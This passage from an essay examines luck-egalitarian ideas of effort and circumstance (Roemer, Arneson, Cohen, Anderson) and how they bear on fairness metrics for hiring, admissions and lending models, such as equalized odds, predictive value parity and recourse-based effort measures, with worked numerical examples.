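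Arneson imagines two native tribes that are alike except that one uses peyote, a psychedelic cactus, in its ceremonies, while the other uses a drink made from a different cactus. If the price of peyote rises sharply, members of the first tribe can ask for a larger subsidy without disowning their religion. In the same way, an employee who will not work on Saturdays can stand by her belief and still object to the disadvantage it brings her. That disadvantage depends on the employer's rota, and a firm that ranks its staff by weekend hours has chosen to impose it.

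Caring duties are a particular problem for the control test. Anderson quotes Roemer's explanation that Arneson and Cohen would not compensate people who choose a self-sacrificing life because society owes nobody compensation for their moral views. She replies that people who look after children or sick relatives, almost all of them women, often have no wage of their own and depend on someone who does. She calls the view "egalitarianism for egoists alone" because, if these people have no claim since they chose to care for others, anyone who wants to avoid poverty should care only for themselves.

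Applying the control test can require a moral judgment, as when a daughter has a gap in her CV because she cared for her father after his stroke. A defender of the test could say that she did not choose the stroke, but she could have avoided the gap by leaving him to cope alone. Whether the gap should count as avoidable depends on whether anyone should expect her to abandon him, and no amount of information about what she was able to do can settle that. Arneson's test requires the same kind of judgment, because it depends on how prudently people could *reasonably* be expected to behave.

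Institutional desert gives a clearer answer for carers who have not yet taken time off. *Relative notions of fairness* argues that people who plan to start a family should have the same chance of a job as equally able and ambitious people who don't, even if their leave will cost the employer money. These applicants have already done what they had reason to think would earn them the job. This argument helps less with the daughter, whose years of caring left her with a weaker record.

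A selector may be able to avoid deciding whether applicants were responsible for criminal records from adolescence. The "Ban the Box" campaign in the United States calls for laws to stop employers asking about criminal history on application forms. Arif Khan and colleagues defend this as a matter of formal equality of opportunity, because it ensures that employers first judge applicants by their qualifications. Nobody has to decide whether a boy of 15 was responsible for a burglary. But the rule also protects a man who committed one at 35, and people who would excuse the boy because of his age may not want to protect the man.

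### The age of moral consent

Arneson's line at the onset of adulthood depends on when adulthood starts. Roemer proposes an age of moral consent, below which nobody is responsible for what they do. He thinks adults should still tell children when they have behaved badly, since that is how children learn what responsibility means. But a child below this age makes no effort in Roemer's sense, because both her nature and her nurture are circumstances. If the age is 16, researchers studying a young adult's income would count everything she did before then, and everything that happened to her, as circumstance. Roemer says that this has "quite radical implications" for redistribution among adults.

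It would also have radical implications for university admissions. Suppose a girl started school at five and applies to university at seventeen and a half. Only 18 months of her twelve and a half years at school came after she turned 16. Her file contains exam results from the age of 15, music certificates, a mathematics prize she won at 13, a reference from her head teacher and her marks from the past year. The exam results, certificates and prize would count as circumstance, and so would anything the head teacher writes about her earlier years. Only her recent marks could show effort, and those depend heavily on what she had learned by 16.

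The university could keep the earlier record and use it to sort applicants into types, comparing each applicant with others who had reached the same point by 16. Suppose pupils with excellent marks at that age average 82 in their next exams, while pupils with middling marks average 64. If the girl has excellent earlier marks and now gets 80, she is slightly below average for her type. A boy with middling earlier marks who now gets 72 is well above average for his. The university would probably credit him with more effort, although she is ahead of him in the subject.

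Roemer would ideally count the child's complete biography as a circumstance. If the university did this literally, every applicant would be the only member of her type and there would be nobody to rank her against, so the university would have to decide which parts of a childhood to record.

The rule disadvantages children who worked hard before 16. If the girl practised mathematics every evening from the age of ten, her practice raised her marks at 16 and so put her into a type where she needs higher marks to reach the same rank. A defender of Roemer could reply that few ten-year-olds practise every evening unless somebody at home encourages it. But her teachers told her for years that good marks would get her to university, so someone who believes in institutional desert will say that the university owes her a place on those terms, whoever encouraged her.

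The university could meet this complaint by announcing its new rule ten years ahead. But low marks at 16 would then help an applicant, and well-advised families would soon find out.

Roemer also mentions a gradual version, in which children become more responsible as they grow up and fully responsible at about 18. This is more plausible than a sudden change at 16, and it would give the girl some credit for her evenings. It also fits Cohen's view that choices can be more or less genuine. But someone would have to decide how much credit a child of 12 or 14 should get, and neither philosopher offers a scale.

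A child's record at 16 already determines much of what she can achieve by 30. Roemer therefore wants governments to spend more on early education and parental leave, so that nearly all children have good skills and a good character by 16. If large differences remain, he would compensate the disadvantaged as adults. Some readers may see the same fact as a reason to lower the age of consent, but Roemer does not.

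### If character is caused, is anything left for effort?

A sceptic might say that Roemer counts too little as circumstance. He includes everything in the girl's first 16 years, and her character at 17 is largely the product of those years. If her character causes her choices, it seems that those choices must be circumstances too, including everything she does at 30. Arneson accepts that if hard determinism is true, meaning that all our choices have prior causes and nobody is responsible for them, then equal opportunity for welfare amounts to equal welfare. A university that accepted hard determinism would have no reason to admit one applicant over another on grounds of effort.

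The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that this argument undermined the egalitarians' own position. If people have no real control over how hard they work, he argued, it is difficult to see why liberals talk so much about the dignity of autonomous persons. Cohen thinks that Nozick misread Rawls, who wrote only that talent and opportunity *influence* effort. But Cohen calls Nozick's reply very powerful against egalitarians who believe that effort is wholly determined.

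Roemer answers the sceptic with compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for actions even if those actions have physical causes. He generally holds people responsible for actions they seem to have chosen through calm, conscious thought. A collaborator on a study of several countries once suggested treating people's brain scans as circumstances, and Roemer strongly opposed it. Every action has a corresponding brain state, whether or not the person is responsible, so finding that state does not show whether they are. He would allow such data to excuse someone only if it came with a causal theory of action.

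That seems right about brain scans. A bad school makes good marks harder for all its pupils to get, but a brain state that accompanies a decision to stop revising may be the decision itself, described in another way. It is less clear what Roemer should say when upbringing has shaped the calm thought itself. A boy at Tom's school might think carefully and decide that university is not for people like him. By the standard of calm thought, he is responsible for not applying, yet Roemer counts such beliefs as effects of circumstance when they are common among children from poor areas.

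Roemer's method would hold the boy responsible only for being more or less reluctant than his schoolmates. As long as people of the same type behave differently, this approach will attribute some of what they do to effort. But the remaining differences also have causes, and Roemer accepts that society may hold people responsible for less as social science discovers more of them. Compatibilism therefore lets him keep treating some differences as effort for now, but it doesn't settle which newly discovered causes should excuse people. A firmer compatibilist would say that a cause excuses someone only if it interfered with his thinking or made the better option unusually hard to take.

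Cohen concedes that his own test may leave political philosophy "up to our necks in the free will problem", and says that this is just tough luck. He adds that we don't need a sharp line between genuine and other choices, because people have less cause for complaint the more they knew when they chose. Suppose two pupils both gave up mathematics at 16 and now can't study engineering. If a teacher warned only one of them, that pupil has the weaker complaint, whatever the truth about free will. A hard determinist would reply that neither pupil is responsible to any degree. Cohen's approach can therefore help only those who already believe in some responsibility to decide how much a person has.

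Institutional desert avoids most of this argument. A bank that promises a lower interest rate to customers who save every month for a year must give it to those who do, even if some of them were born thrifty, because it made the promise. But institutional desert doesn't settle what the bank should promise. If hardly anyone on a low income can save every month, a critic will question whether the offer was fair, probably by appealing to control.

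### Intrusive and demeaning judgments

Even if philosophers agreed on a test, it might be wrong to apply it to people. Anderson objects that luck egalitarians require "demeaning and intrusive judgments" of how well people exercise responsibility. She describes a man who took up smoking as a soldier and now has lung cancer. To decide whether the state should pay for his treatment, officials would have to ask whether he should have resisted more firmly, given the stress of combat and pressure from his comrades, and whether he had a good chance to stop after the war. Norman Daniels, whom Roemer quotes at second hand, makes a similar complaint.

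Roemer replies that a government can choose policies that don't require inquiring into individuals' lives. In his example, rich and poor people get cancer but only the poor get tuberculosis. Smoking, diet and exercise affect people's risk of both diseases. A health ministry that wants to bring the life expectancy of the poor closer to that of the rich can spend more on each case of tuberculosis, while hospitals treat everyone with the same illness the same way. Doctors don't have to ask about a patient's income or habits. If the ministry needs such details to work out the best budget, it can collect them from a small random sample of patients.

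This is a good reply for hospital budgets, but it can fail for a score that ranks individuals. The university with eight applicants and four places could avoid personal questions by looking only at the school each applicant attended, which it already knows. It might then add the 20 points for a weak school but not the 15 for parents without degrees. The top four scores would be 90, 90, 80 and 80, all belonging to children of graduates. Under the raw scores, one place would have gone to an applicant whose parents have no degrees, so adjusting only for school would leave applicants who were disadvantaged at home worse off than making no adjustment.

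The university could survey a random sample of past applicants to work out how many points to add for parents without degrees, but it would still not know which current applicants have such parents. The same is true of caring duties and religious limits on working hours. The university or employer could make the questions optional, but then applicants who kept their answers private would not get the allowance. It could also have a model guess the answers from names and postcodes. That would spare applicants a form, but many people would find it more intrusive, and applicants the model guessed wrongly about might never know.

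Roemer's reply therefore works for selection only when the allowance depends on something public, such as the applicant's school. Some American states meet this condition when they guarantee university places to the top pupils of each high school (the top 10 percent in Texas), because they don't ask why any particular pupil did well or badly.

His reply also deals mainly with the charge of intrusion, but Anderson thinks the reasons for an allowance can be insulting even if officials never ask a question. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends out cheques with a letter telling people they are receiving money because they are stupid, untalented or ugly. Keeping the letter secret would not help, she argues, because the policy would still be based on pity.

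This is a serious objection to making allowance for low ability or weak willpower. It is much weaker against an allowance for a bad school, because a letter explaining that allowance would criticise the school. Anderson's examples also concern what citizens can claim from the state, whereas an employer with one post and two applicants has to compare them somehow. Comparing their qualifications needn't insult either of them, but judging why one is less qualified risks doing so. Ranking applicants within types involves such a judgment, even though nobody has asked them anything, because a low rank implies that the person did not try very hard.

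Anderson also cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's warning that when rewards depend on this kind of merit, people have to follow others' judgments of how they should have used their opportunities. If the accounting firm had announced that it would make allowances for students who cared for a relative but not for those who took paid work, Tom would have had a reason to give up his night shifts and move in with his grandmother, whether or not she needed him.

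## What common fairness metrics assume about desert

A firm that doesn't want to judge its applicants can check its model against a standard fairness metric instead of listing their circumstances. It might require equal rates of offers to applicants from richer and poorer homes (*demographic parity*) or equal error rates for both groups (*equalized odds*). Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) argued in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* that anyone who chooses such a metric in the name of equal opportunity has taken a position on what people deserve.

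### Roemer's terms applied to a model

Heidari and colleagues treat the predictive model as a policy in Roemer's sense. They divide each person's recorded features into those we may hold the person accountable for and those that are morally irrelevant, which serve as the person's circumstances. They assume that somebody has already decided which features belong in each group.

In place of effort they put *effort-based utility*, written *d*, which is what a person ought to receive on the strength of his accountable features alone. For an employee, it might be the salary that his education and experience justify. His *actual utility*, *a*, is what he gets as a result of the model's prediction. The difference is his advantage:

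*u* = *a* − *d*

An employee who ought to earn £30,000 but earns £33,000 has an advantage of £3,000. Any real model makes mistakes, some helpful to people and some harmful. On this account, equality of opportunity requires that people with the same *d* have the same chances of being helped or harmed, whatever their circumstances. Heidari and colleagues call this the Rawlsian version.

Nobody can observe *d*, so somebody has to choose a stand-in for it. Different choices lead to different metrics.

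### Deriving two metrics

Suppose the accounting firm assumes that applicants deserve an offer if and only if they would earn a good appraisal. Then *d* is the true label, 1 for a good appraisal and 0 for a bad one, and *a* is 1 for an offer and 0 for a rejection.

| Applicant | Deserves (*d*) | Receives (*a*) | Advantage (*u*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would do well, gets an offer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Would do well, gets rejected | 1 | 0 | −1 |
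| Would do badly, gets an offer | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Would do badly, gets rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Applicants who would do well differ only in whether the firm wrongly rejects them, so their prospects are equal across backgrounds if the firm wrongly rejects the same share of them in each group (equal false negative rates). Applicants who would do badly have equal prospects if the firm wrongly accepts the same share of them in each group (equal false positive rates). Equalized odds requires both conditions.

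Now suppose the firm assumes that everyone equally deserves an offer, and sets *d* at 1 for all. It no longer has any reason to compare good applicants separately from bad ones. An offer gives an advantage of 0 and a rejection gives −1, so prospects are equal only if the firm makes offers to the same share of each group, as demographic parity requires.

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, read demographic parity more mildly, as assuming that groups are equally deserving *on average*. This is still a strong assumption, but it is easier to believe because it allows that some applicants in each group deserve more than others. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects that demographic parity would count a model as unfair even if its output is correlated with gender only because gender is correlated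 with education, which he treats as a legitimate feature. Whether that is a fault depends on where one draws the line between effort and circumstance. Someone who regards unequal schooling as a circumstance may want the metric to detect it.

Both derivations also assume that a favourable decision is worth the same to everyone who receives it. Heidari and colleagues illustrate demographic parity with an invasive medical examination, which benefits people who have the disease and harms people who don't. They suppose that all patients equally deserve the right treatment. But *a* then depends on whether the decision is correct, so the same reasoning leads to equal accuracy rather than equal rates of examination. Weerts and colleagues point out that if poor nutrition has made a disease more common in one group, demographic parity would require doctors to diagnose fewer of that group's members,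 and those left undiagnosed would miss preventive treatment.

### Ranks and predictions

Heidari and colleagues also define a version of equal opportunity based on Roemer's within-type rank. They imagine four job applicants, with gender as the circumstance and years of education as effort. Alice and Bob have five years each, Anna has three and Ben has seven. The Rawlsian version gives Alice and Bob the same prospects because they have the same education. In the rank-based version, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, because she ranks first of the two women and he ranks first of the two men. Bob may therefore end up with a worse job than Alice, despite having as much education.

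Heidari and colleagues say that, in the Rawlsian version, circumstances must not affect effort. Years of education would rarely meet that condition, for the reasons that led Roemer to prefer ranks.

Heidari and colleagues use the rank-based version to derive a third metric, *predictive value parity*, which requires predictions to be equally reliable for every group. If 80 percent of the richer applicants whom the model marks as good turn out to be good, the same should be true of 80 percent of the poorer applicants it marks as good. The share of applicants marked as bad who turn out to be bad should also be the same for both groups. To derive this metric, they reverse the earlier roles, treating the model's prediction as what a person deserves and the true outcome as what the person receives.

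Heidari and colleagues defend the idea that people deserve whatever a model predicts, though it seems odd. One of their examples is drink-driving, where the law punishes equally risky drivers equally although only some of them crash. Another is an online course with a hard oral exam. Students who fail must wait a year to try again, so the platform uses each student's study records to predict whether they will pass. Passing is the benefit, and students are responsible for their chances because the predictions reflect how they studied.

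The drink-driving example is persuasive because whether a drunk driver meets another car is mostly luck. The exam example is less persuasive. If Tom had taken this course during his degree, his records would have shown short, irregular sessions fitted around his night shifts, and a prediction based on those records would have reflected the shifts as well as his diligence.

The proof also has a gap, because it treats "predicted to pass" as one rank and "predicted to fail" as another, which isn't what Roemer means by a rank. Suppose the platform predicts that 60 percent of one group will pass and 30 percent of another. The middle student in the first group is then predicted to pass, and the middle student in the second is predicted to fail. Roemer would compare these two students with each other, but predictive value parity compares each with people who got the same prediction. The two comparisons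 are the same only if an equal share of each group gets a favourable prediction, so the link between this metric and luck egalitarianism is weaker than the proof suggests.

### Why the metrics conflict

Jon Kleinberg and co-authors, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that a model cannot satisfy both equalized odds and predictive value parity unless its predictions are perfect or the good outcome is equally common in every group.

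Loi, Herlitz and Heidari illustrate the conflict in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (2023) with a borrowed example. A fallible grader marks 606 papers, half by Buddhist students and half by Muslim students.

| Students | Papers worth an A | Of these, graded A | Papers worth a B | Of these, graded B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist | 102 | 2 | 201 | 200 |
| Muslim | 201 | 200 | 102 | 2 |

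In each group, two thirds of the A grades and two thirds of the B grades are correct, so the grader satisfies predictive value parity. But a Buddhist student whose paper is worth an A has a 2 percent chance of getting one, while a Muslim student with an equally good paper has a chance of more than 99 percent.

Heidari and colleagues say that the two metrics rest on irreconcilable claims about desert. Anyone who thinks students deserve the grade their paper is worth will compare students with equally good papers and conclude that the grader is grossly unfair. Defending the grader with predictive value parity would require saying that students deserve whatever grade they were given and that the quality of the paper is the benefit they receive, which nobody believes about exams. Heidari and colleagues argue that in most settings at most one of the two claims is acceptable, so there is no moral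 need to satisfy both metrics.

This is a good reason not to want both metrics, but it doesn't explain why we can't have both. If equal numbers of Buddhist and Muslim students had written A papers, one grader could have satisfied both metrics, even though their claims about desert would have been just as different. The metrics clash because the two groups wrote different numbers of A papers. It also doesn't help people who disagree about desert in a particular case to learn that only one of them can be right.

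In *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022) associate predictive value parity with rewarding past performance and equalized odds with estimating future performance fairly. They argue that no contest can do both when people have had unequal chances in life. They apply this to COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, defended it by arguing that its scores were equally reliable for black and white defendants. The news organisation ProPublica objected that it overestimated the risk posed by black defendants and underestimated the risk posed by white defendants. Arif Khan and colleagues find ProPublica's objection more compelling because the tool was meant to predict the future, though they think nobody should use it.

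In 2021, Arif Khan and colleagues listed equalized odds among attempts to apply Rawls's fair equality of opportunity. A year later they classed it as a stricter kind of *formal* equality of opportunity, which corrects tests that underestimate some groups. Either reading can be defended, so we can't tell what a firm believes about desert just from the metric it uses. They also complained in 2021 that mathematical proofs hide the moral views that practitioners ought to be able to state. That seems a little harsh on Heidari and colleagues, whose proofs require a firm to say what it takes *a* and *d* to be. But a firm that only cites the theorem has not given a reason for those choices.

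### Can a label stand for desert?

The case for equalized odds depends on the true label, which in lending is usually whether the borrower repaid. Heidari and colleagues warn that labels may reflect past injustice. They also say that circumstances must not affect *d*, and therefore calculate it only from the accountable features and the label. But circumstances can still affect *d* through the label, so their definition does not exclude that injustice. Suppose two borrowers each lose a month's wages through illness. One has parents who pay the instalment, and the other misses it. The bank records a repayment and a default, and if it uses these labels as *d*, it treats the borrower with richer parents as more deserving.

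Weerts and colleagues distinguish two ways circumstances can affect a person's record. They may change what the person is able to do, as when single mothers with unpredictable expenses actually miss more payments. Or they may distort the record itself, as when clerks let men pay late but mark women as late payers. Similarly, an employee may do worse work because of a worse education, or may get a worse appraisal for equally good work.

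A distorted record can make equalized odds useless. Suppose a firm has 100 employees from richer homes and 100 from poorer homes, and 50 in each group do good work. Managers give good appraisals to all 50 good workers from richer homes but to only 30 of those from poorer homes. A model that reproduced these appraisals perfectly would satisfy equalized odds, since it would make no errors by the firm's own measure, but it would turn down 20 good workers from poorer homes. Weerts and colleagues conclude that the firm must assume something about how common good work actually is in each group. If it assumes equal rates, as would be correct here, it has a case for demographic parity, though it can't use its data to check that assumption.

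An accurate repayment record measures merit from the bank's point of view, but the bank can't infer from it that people who default deserve less. One response is to return to demographic parity, on the ground that the groups would have repaid equally often in a just society. Weerts and colleagues accept this argument only if a favorable decision benefits everyone who receives it. Loans don't meet that condition, because they harm borrowers who can't repay them.

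They think equalized odds may be defensible in that case, for a reason that doesn't depend on the label measuring desert. If injustice has made women more likely to default, an ordinary model will wrongly reject more creditworthy women than creditworthy men. Equalizing the error rates means treating women more leniently, and a bank might do so because women have already suffered the injustice. So someone can use equalized odds without accepting the claim about desert that Heidari and colleagues find in it, if they have another argument for using it.

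A further doubt arises when the label records something that happens after the decision. People deserve things because of what they have done, and when Tom applies for a loan he has neither repaid it nor defaulted. The bank may have a good commercial reason to refuse him if it expects a default, but it is much harder to say that he *deserves* to be refused for something he hasn't done.

*Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) suggests that where past decisions were unfair, a model should estimate the "desert decision" instead of predicting the decision somebody actually made. This is a better aim than copying old appraisals, but somebody still has to say which influences on those decisions were unfair.

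### Helping the worst-off group

Roemer saw that a decision maker can achieve strict equality only by making some people worse off, without making anyone better off. Weerts and colleagues describe a method of enforcing equalized odds that sometimes does this. If a model is more accurate for one group than another, the method may randomize some decisions about the better-served group until that group's error rates are as bad as the other's. In disease detection, this would harm patients in the better-served group without helping anyone in the other.

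Heidari and colleagues avoid the problem with a measure modelled on Roemer's. For each group *z*, they average the utility of its *n*_z members, and then look at the group with the lowest average:

*F*(*h*) = min_z (1/*n*_z) Σ *u*ᵢ

They choose the model *h* that maximizes *F* while keeping the prediction error below a limit, *ε*. They combine percentiles by averaging within each type before taking the minimum, which they chose from Roemer's three methods because it is easier to compute.

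They consider it a benefit that nobody has to specify *d*, since *u* can be any measure of how people fare. But averaging over the percentiles also removes any comparison between people who tried equally hard. Suppose four applicants from poorer homes compete for two posts, and two of them deserve a post. If the firm hires the deserving two, all four have an advantage of 0. If it hires the other two, the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, so the average is 0 in both cases.

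Only the error limit protects the deserving pair, and only if the label reflects what they deserve. The firm could include effort in *u*, for instance by giving more weight to a post that goes to someone near the top of their type, but it would then need to measure effort.

To illustrate the measure, Heidari and colleagues used a dataset of 1,994 American communities, each with 101 features, and fitted a linear model to predict violent crime. They reversed and rescaled the crime figures so that 1 meant the least crime. They then compared neighbourhoods where most residents were white with those where most were not. If *y* is the actual figure and *ŷ* the prediction, their utility functions were:

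- mostly white neighbourhoods: *u* = (1 + 0.5*ŷy*) − 0.5*ŷ*
- other neighbourhoods: *u* = (1 + 3*ŷy* + 2*ŷ*) − *y*

They say they made these functions up. The subtracted term stands for desert, so what white neighbourhoods deserve depends on their predicted crime, while what the other neighbourhoods deserve depends on their actual crime.

As Heidari and colleagues relaxed the error limit, the worse-off group's average utility rose, but so did the gaps between the two groups' errors. A method designed to control those gaps soon brought them to zero but left the worse-off group with low utility. They conclude that using the wrong metric can devastate a disadvantaged group.

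Much of this result comes from the invented functions. If every prediction were correct, the white neighbourhoods would have utilities between 0.875 and 1, and all the others would have at least 1, so the "worse-off group" would be the white one. Under these functions, a more favourable prediction never helps a white neighbourhood and usually hurts it. The comparison method makes predictions as favourable as the error limit allows, so it is hardly surprising that it did badly. The experiment demonstrates how the measure works, but it isn't evidence about what any metric does to real neighbourhoods.

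### Fair equality of chances

Five years later, two of the original authors returned to the problem with the philosopher Anders Herlitz and kept less of Roemer. The principle that Loi and colleagues call *fair equality of chances* requires that

*E*(*U* | *g*, *j*) = *E*(*U* | *g*′, *j*)

for any two groups *g* and *g*′. Here *U* is the benefit or harm at stake, and *j* is a value of the *justifier*, *J*, meaning whatever justifies unequal outcomes in the case at hand. In words, people with an equal claim to a benefit should have the same expectation of receiving it, whichever group they belong to.

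The justifier can be need or contribution instead of effort. Loi and colleagues imagine a city that gives cash to keep children in school, and they assume the cash should go to those who would otherwise drop out. The justifier is then the true label, the benefit is the decision to pay, and equalized odds follows. A child who would drop out has a claim to the money without having worked for it, so in this case the metric implies nothing about effort.

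Predictive value parity follows if the roles are reversed, so that the decision is the justifier and the true outcome is the benefit. This proof doesn't require subtracting *d* or treating two predictions as ranks, so it avoids the gap in the earlier one. A convincing case is still hard to find. Loi and colleagues give the example of a company that lets amateurs drive racing cars but advises riskier drivers not to. If drivers who ignore the advice lose their claim to safety, those cleared to race should have the same chance of surviving, whatever group they belong to. They admit that they picked an unusual moral theory to make the example work, and suggest insurance as a more realistic use.

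Fair equality of chances is also restricted to *socially salient* groups, those that affect how people treat one another in many areas of life, whereas Roemer would compensate for any circumstance on a society's list. A court procedure that wrongly convicts more black people than white people is therefore unfair, while one that wrongly convicts more people born on odd dates than on even ones may still be fair, although the convictions are unjust. The principle protects Tom only if his social class is salient in this sense, which it probably is in Britain. Having attended a school that taught no advanced mathematics probably isn't salient, even though it may have held him back more.

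The cause of the inequality matters less to Loi and colleagues. Suppose a grader is worse at marking young people's papers, and one religious group happens to be younger. Religion plays no part in the errors, but Loi and colleagues still call the grader unfair to that group if the age difference is a lasting feature of the society. The philosopher Beigang thinks this grader is biased against the young, not against the religious group. People who want to know *why* two groups fare differently will side with him, and will need causal criteria to make that distinction.

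The principle is only a necessary condition of fairness, so a procedure can satisfy it and still be unfair. Neither metric follows from it if the same decision is worth more to one group than another. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) derives predictive value parity only on the explicit assumption that an outcome's value doesn't depend on group membership. Weerts and colleagues point out that a job interview is probably worth more to someone who is unemployed. A firm whose poorer applicants are more often out of work therefore can't take that assumption for granted.

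None of this makes the label more trustworthy. Loi and colleagues concede that there may never be a real-world label good enough to make equalized odds the right criterion, either because the records are biased or because nothing in the data corresponds to the moral claim. If the accounting firm decides to give its trainee posts to the applicants who have done most with what they had, it can't identify them from its old appraisals.

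## Measuring effort from data

If old appraisals can't identify the applicants who have achieved the most given their circumstances, the accounting firm needs other evidence of effort. Some researchers measure how much a rejected applicant would have to change to get an offer, on the view that a fair model shouldn't require more change from one group than from another. Others use several years of a person's record to measure how much she has already improved.

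### The distance to an offer

In computer science, *recourse* is the change a rejected person would have to make to obtain a favourable decision. If a bank rejects a woman with a credit score of 640 and would accept her at 680, her recourse is an increase of 40 points. A model can pass the standard fairness metrics and still leave one group's rejected applicants much further from acceptance. Suppose the bank satisfies demographic parity by lending to half the applicants in each of two groups. The rejected applicants might be 10 points short on average in one group and 100 points short in the other.

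Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019), in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, compare groups in two ways that mirror each other. *Bounded-effort* unfairness fixes the effort and compares the rewards. For each group, the auditor works out

average of (largest reward available for effort of at most *δ*)

*Threshold-reward* unfairness fixes the reward and compares the efforts:

average of (smallest effort that brings a reward of at least *δ*)

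The reward is the improvement in the model's decision or prediction, and *δ* is a limit that the auditor chooses. The model is unfair to the extent that the averages differ between groups. Heidari and colleagues justify a limit on effort with research suggesting that people have limited willpower. They justify a minimum reward with the economist Amartya Sen's view that fairness concerns what people are able to achieve.

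Both calculations need a unit of effort. Heidari and colleagues borrow the within-type rank from Roemer and apply it to one feature at a time. For a person in group *s*, raising a feature from *x* to *x*′ takes effort of

max{0, *Q*ₛ(*x*′) − *Q*ₛ(*x*)}

where *Q*ₛ(*x*) is the share of the group with a value of *x* or lower. They average this over all the features, and treat a change in something fixed, such as race, as infinitely hard.

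Suppose the accounting firm looks only at a numeracy test, on which its applicants scored as follows:

| Score | Richer applicants at or below it | Poorer applicants at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 50% |
| 70 | 50% | 80% |
| 80 | 80% | 90% |

The firm makes offers to applicants who score at least 70. It has rejected one applicant from each group with a score of 60, so both need ten more points. The richer applicant would have to move up 10 percentage points within her group, and the poorer applicant 30 within his. By the threshold-reward calculation, the firm therefore demands three times as much effort from him. If the auditor instead allows each of them 10 percentage points of effort, only the richer applicant gets an offer.

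Now suppose the firm makes offers at 80 and has rejected two applicants who scored 70. Both again need ten more points, but the richer applicant would have to overtake 30% of the richer group, and the poorer one only 10% of the poorer group. Heidari and colleagues say that a change is hard if very few people in the group have achieved it, which is true of a score of 80 among the poorer applicants. But their formula measures effort by how many people an applicant would overtake. Few poorer applicants score between 70 and 80, so the formula rates reaching 80 as easy for them, even though few of them have done it. A firm that relied on the formula might conclude that its test was harder on richer applicants.

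The verdict can also change in real data. Heidari and colleagues trained three models to predict the final grades of 649 pupils at two Portuguese schools. Under the threshold-reward calculation, their linear model was unfair to men, unfair to women or perfectly fair, depending on the reward they chose. They therefore also offer a version without a limit, which gives each person whatever change maximises reward minus effort and then compares the groups. This removes one arbitrary choice but adds another, because Heidari and colleagues simply subtract effort from reward, when somebody has to decide how many marks a given rise in rank is worth.

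Their measure does pick up something that error rates miss. They compared a model that used only features pupils could change, such as study time, with one that also used fixed features, such as parents' education. Both were wrong by about two marks out of 20 on average, but the gap between the sexes in reward minus effort was 0.04 for the first model and 0.53 for the second. The second model gave study time only a quarter of the weight, so studying more would have raised a pupil's predicted grade by much less. (It also used a setting that shrinks all the weights, so the fixed features may not be the whole reason.)

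### Raw change and real cost

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness through Equality of Effort*, fix the outcome as well, but they count raw change instead of rank. They pick one legitimate variable, such as education, and a target probability *γ*, and find

Ψ(*γ*) = the lowest level *t* at which E[*Y*(*t*)] ≥ *γ*

E[*Y*(*t*)] is the estimated chance of a good outcome if people had level *t* of the variable. To check whether a model or a society treats a particular woman fairly, the method compares Ψ for women like her with Ψ for men like her.

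Huang and colleagues tried this on a well-known set of American census records, with education in five levels and income as the outcome. For a target chance of 0.7, men needed level 3 (some college or an associate degree) and women needed level 4 (a bachelor's degree or more). The researchers made each estimate with three statistical methods and describe the results as generally consistent. But under one method, women's chance at the highest level was only 0.485, so no amount of education would have been enough to reach the target. All three methods also assume that nothing outside the data affects both education and income, although family wealth could easily do so.

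A bigger problem for anyone interested in desert is that the measure counts a step in education the same whoever takes it. Huang and colleagues say it leaves out the money and other resources a change requires. Ruth could have taken another year at university at her parents' expense, while Tom would have needed another year of night shifts. The measure would treat the two years as equal efforts.

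*Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler, 2022) allows several variables to change at once and assigns an effort score to changing each one. It also rules out impossible changes, such as becoming younger. An auditor could in principle assign education a higher score for people without savings, but somebody would have to decide how much higher, and that decision depends on where they draw the boundary between circumstance and effort.

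When some changes are impossible, some people will have no recourse. Raimondi and colleagues count these people separately, because leaving them out can make a model look fair. If half the rejected applicants from poorer homes have no way of qualifying, the rest may need no more effort than richer applicants, and comparing average effort would then show no difference. In their tests, though, everyone had some recourse and every variable had the same weight, so these refinements did not affect the results.

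### Whom to include in the comparison

An average can also mislead when everyone has some recourse. In 2019, Gupta and co-authors proposed that rejected people in each group should, on average, be the same distance from acceptance. In *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), Gohar, Tang and colleagues point out that a few extreme cases can dominate this average. If three rejected applicants in one group each need 5 more points, and three in another need 5, 5 and 50, the averages are 5 and 20, although five of the six applicants need only 5 points.

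In *Equal Improvability*, Guldogan, Zeng and colleagues (2022) fix an effort budget and compare the share of each group's rejected members who could qualify within it. Suppose two groups each have three rejected applicants, and a budget of 10 points would let all three qualify in the first group but only two in the second. The result is the same whether the third applicant in the second group needs 50 points or 500. Whether that is desirable depends on why she needs so many. If her score is a recording error, the auditor should ignore it, but if she had the worst start in life of anyone in the data, she is the person Roemer would most want to help.

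The result also depends on whether a measure divides by the whole group or only by its rejected members. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups. The firm rejects 20 from the richer group and 80 from the poorer group, and 10 of those rejected in each group could qualify within the budget. For a yes-or-no decision like this one, bounded effort compares the share of the whole group that is rejected but could qualify. That share is 10 percent in both groups, so the firm passes. Guldogan and colleagues compare the share of rejected people who could qualify, which is 50 percent in the richer group and 12.5 percent in the poorer one.

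Their criterion has the opposite weakness, since it ignores how many people the firm rejected. If half the rejected applicants in each group could qualify, the firm would pass even though it had rejected 80 people from one group and 20 from the other. They prove that a model satisfying any two of demographic parity, bounded effort and their own criterion must satisfy the third, because the bounded-effort share is the rejection rate multiplied by the share of rejected people who could qualify.

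### Trying again

These calculations also assume that the standard stays fixed while people improve. Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*. In their example, a school rejects two pupils, Anne and Dawn, for a gifted programme and tells them how much to raise their maths scores. Anne was just below the cut-off and gets in at her next attempt. Dawn started much lower, and the school rejects her three more times although she improves substantially each time.

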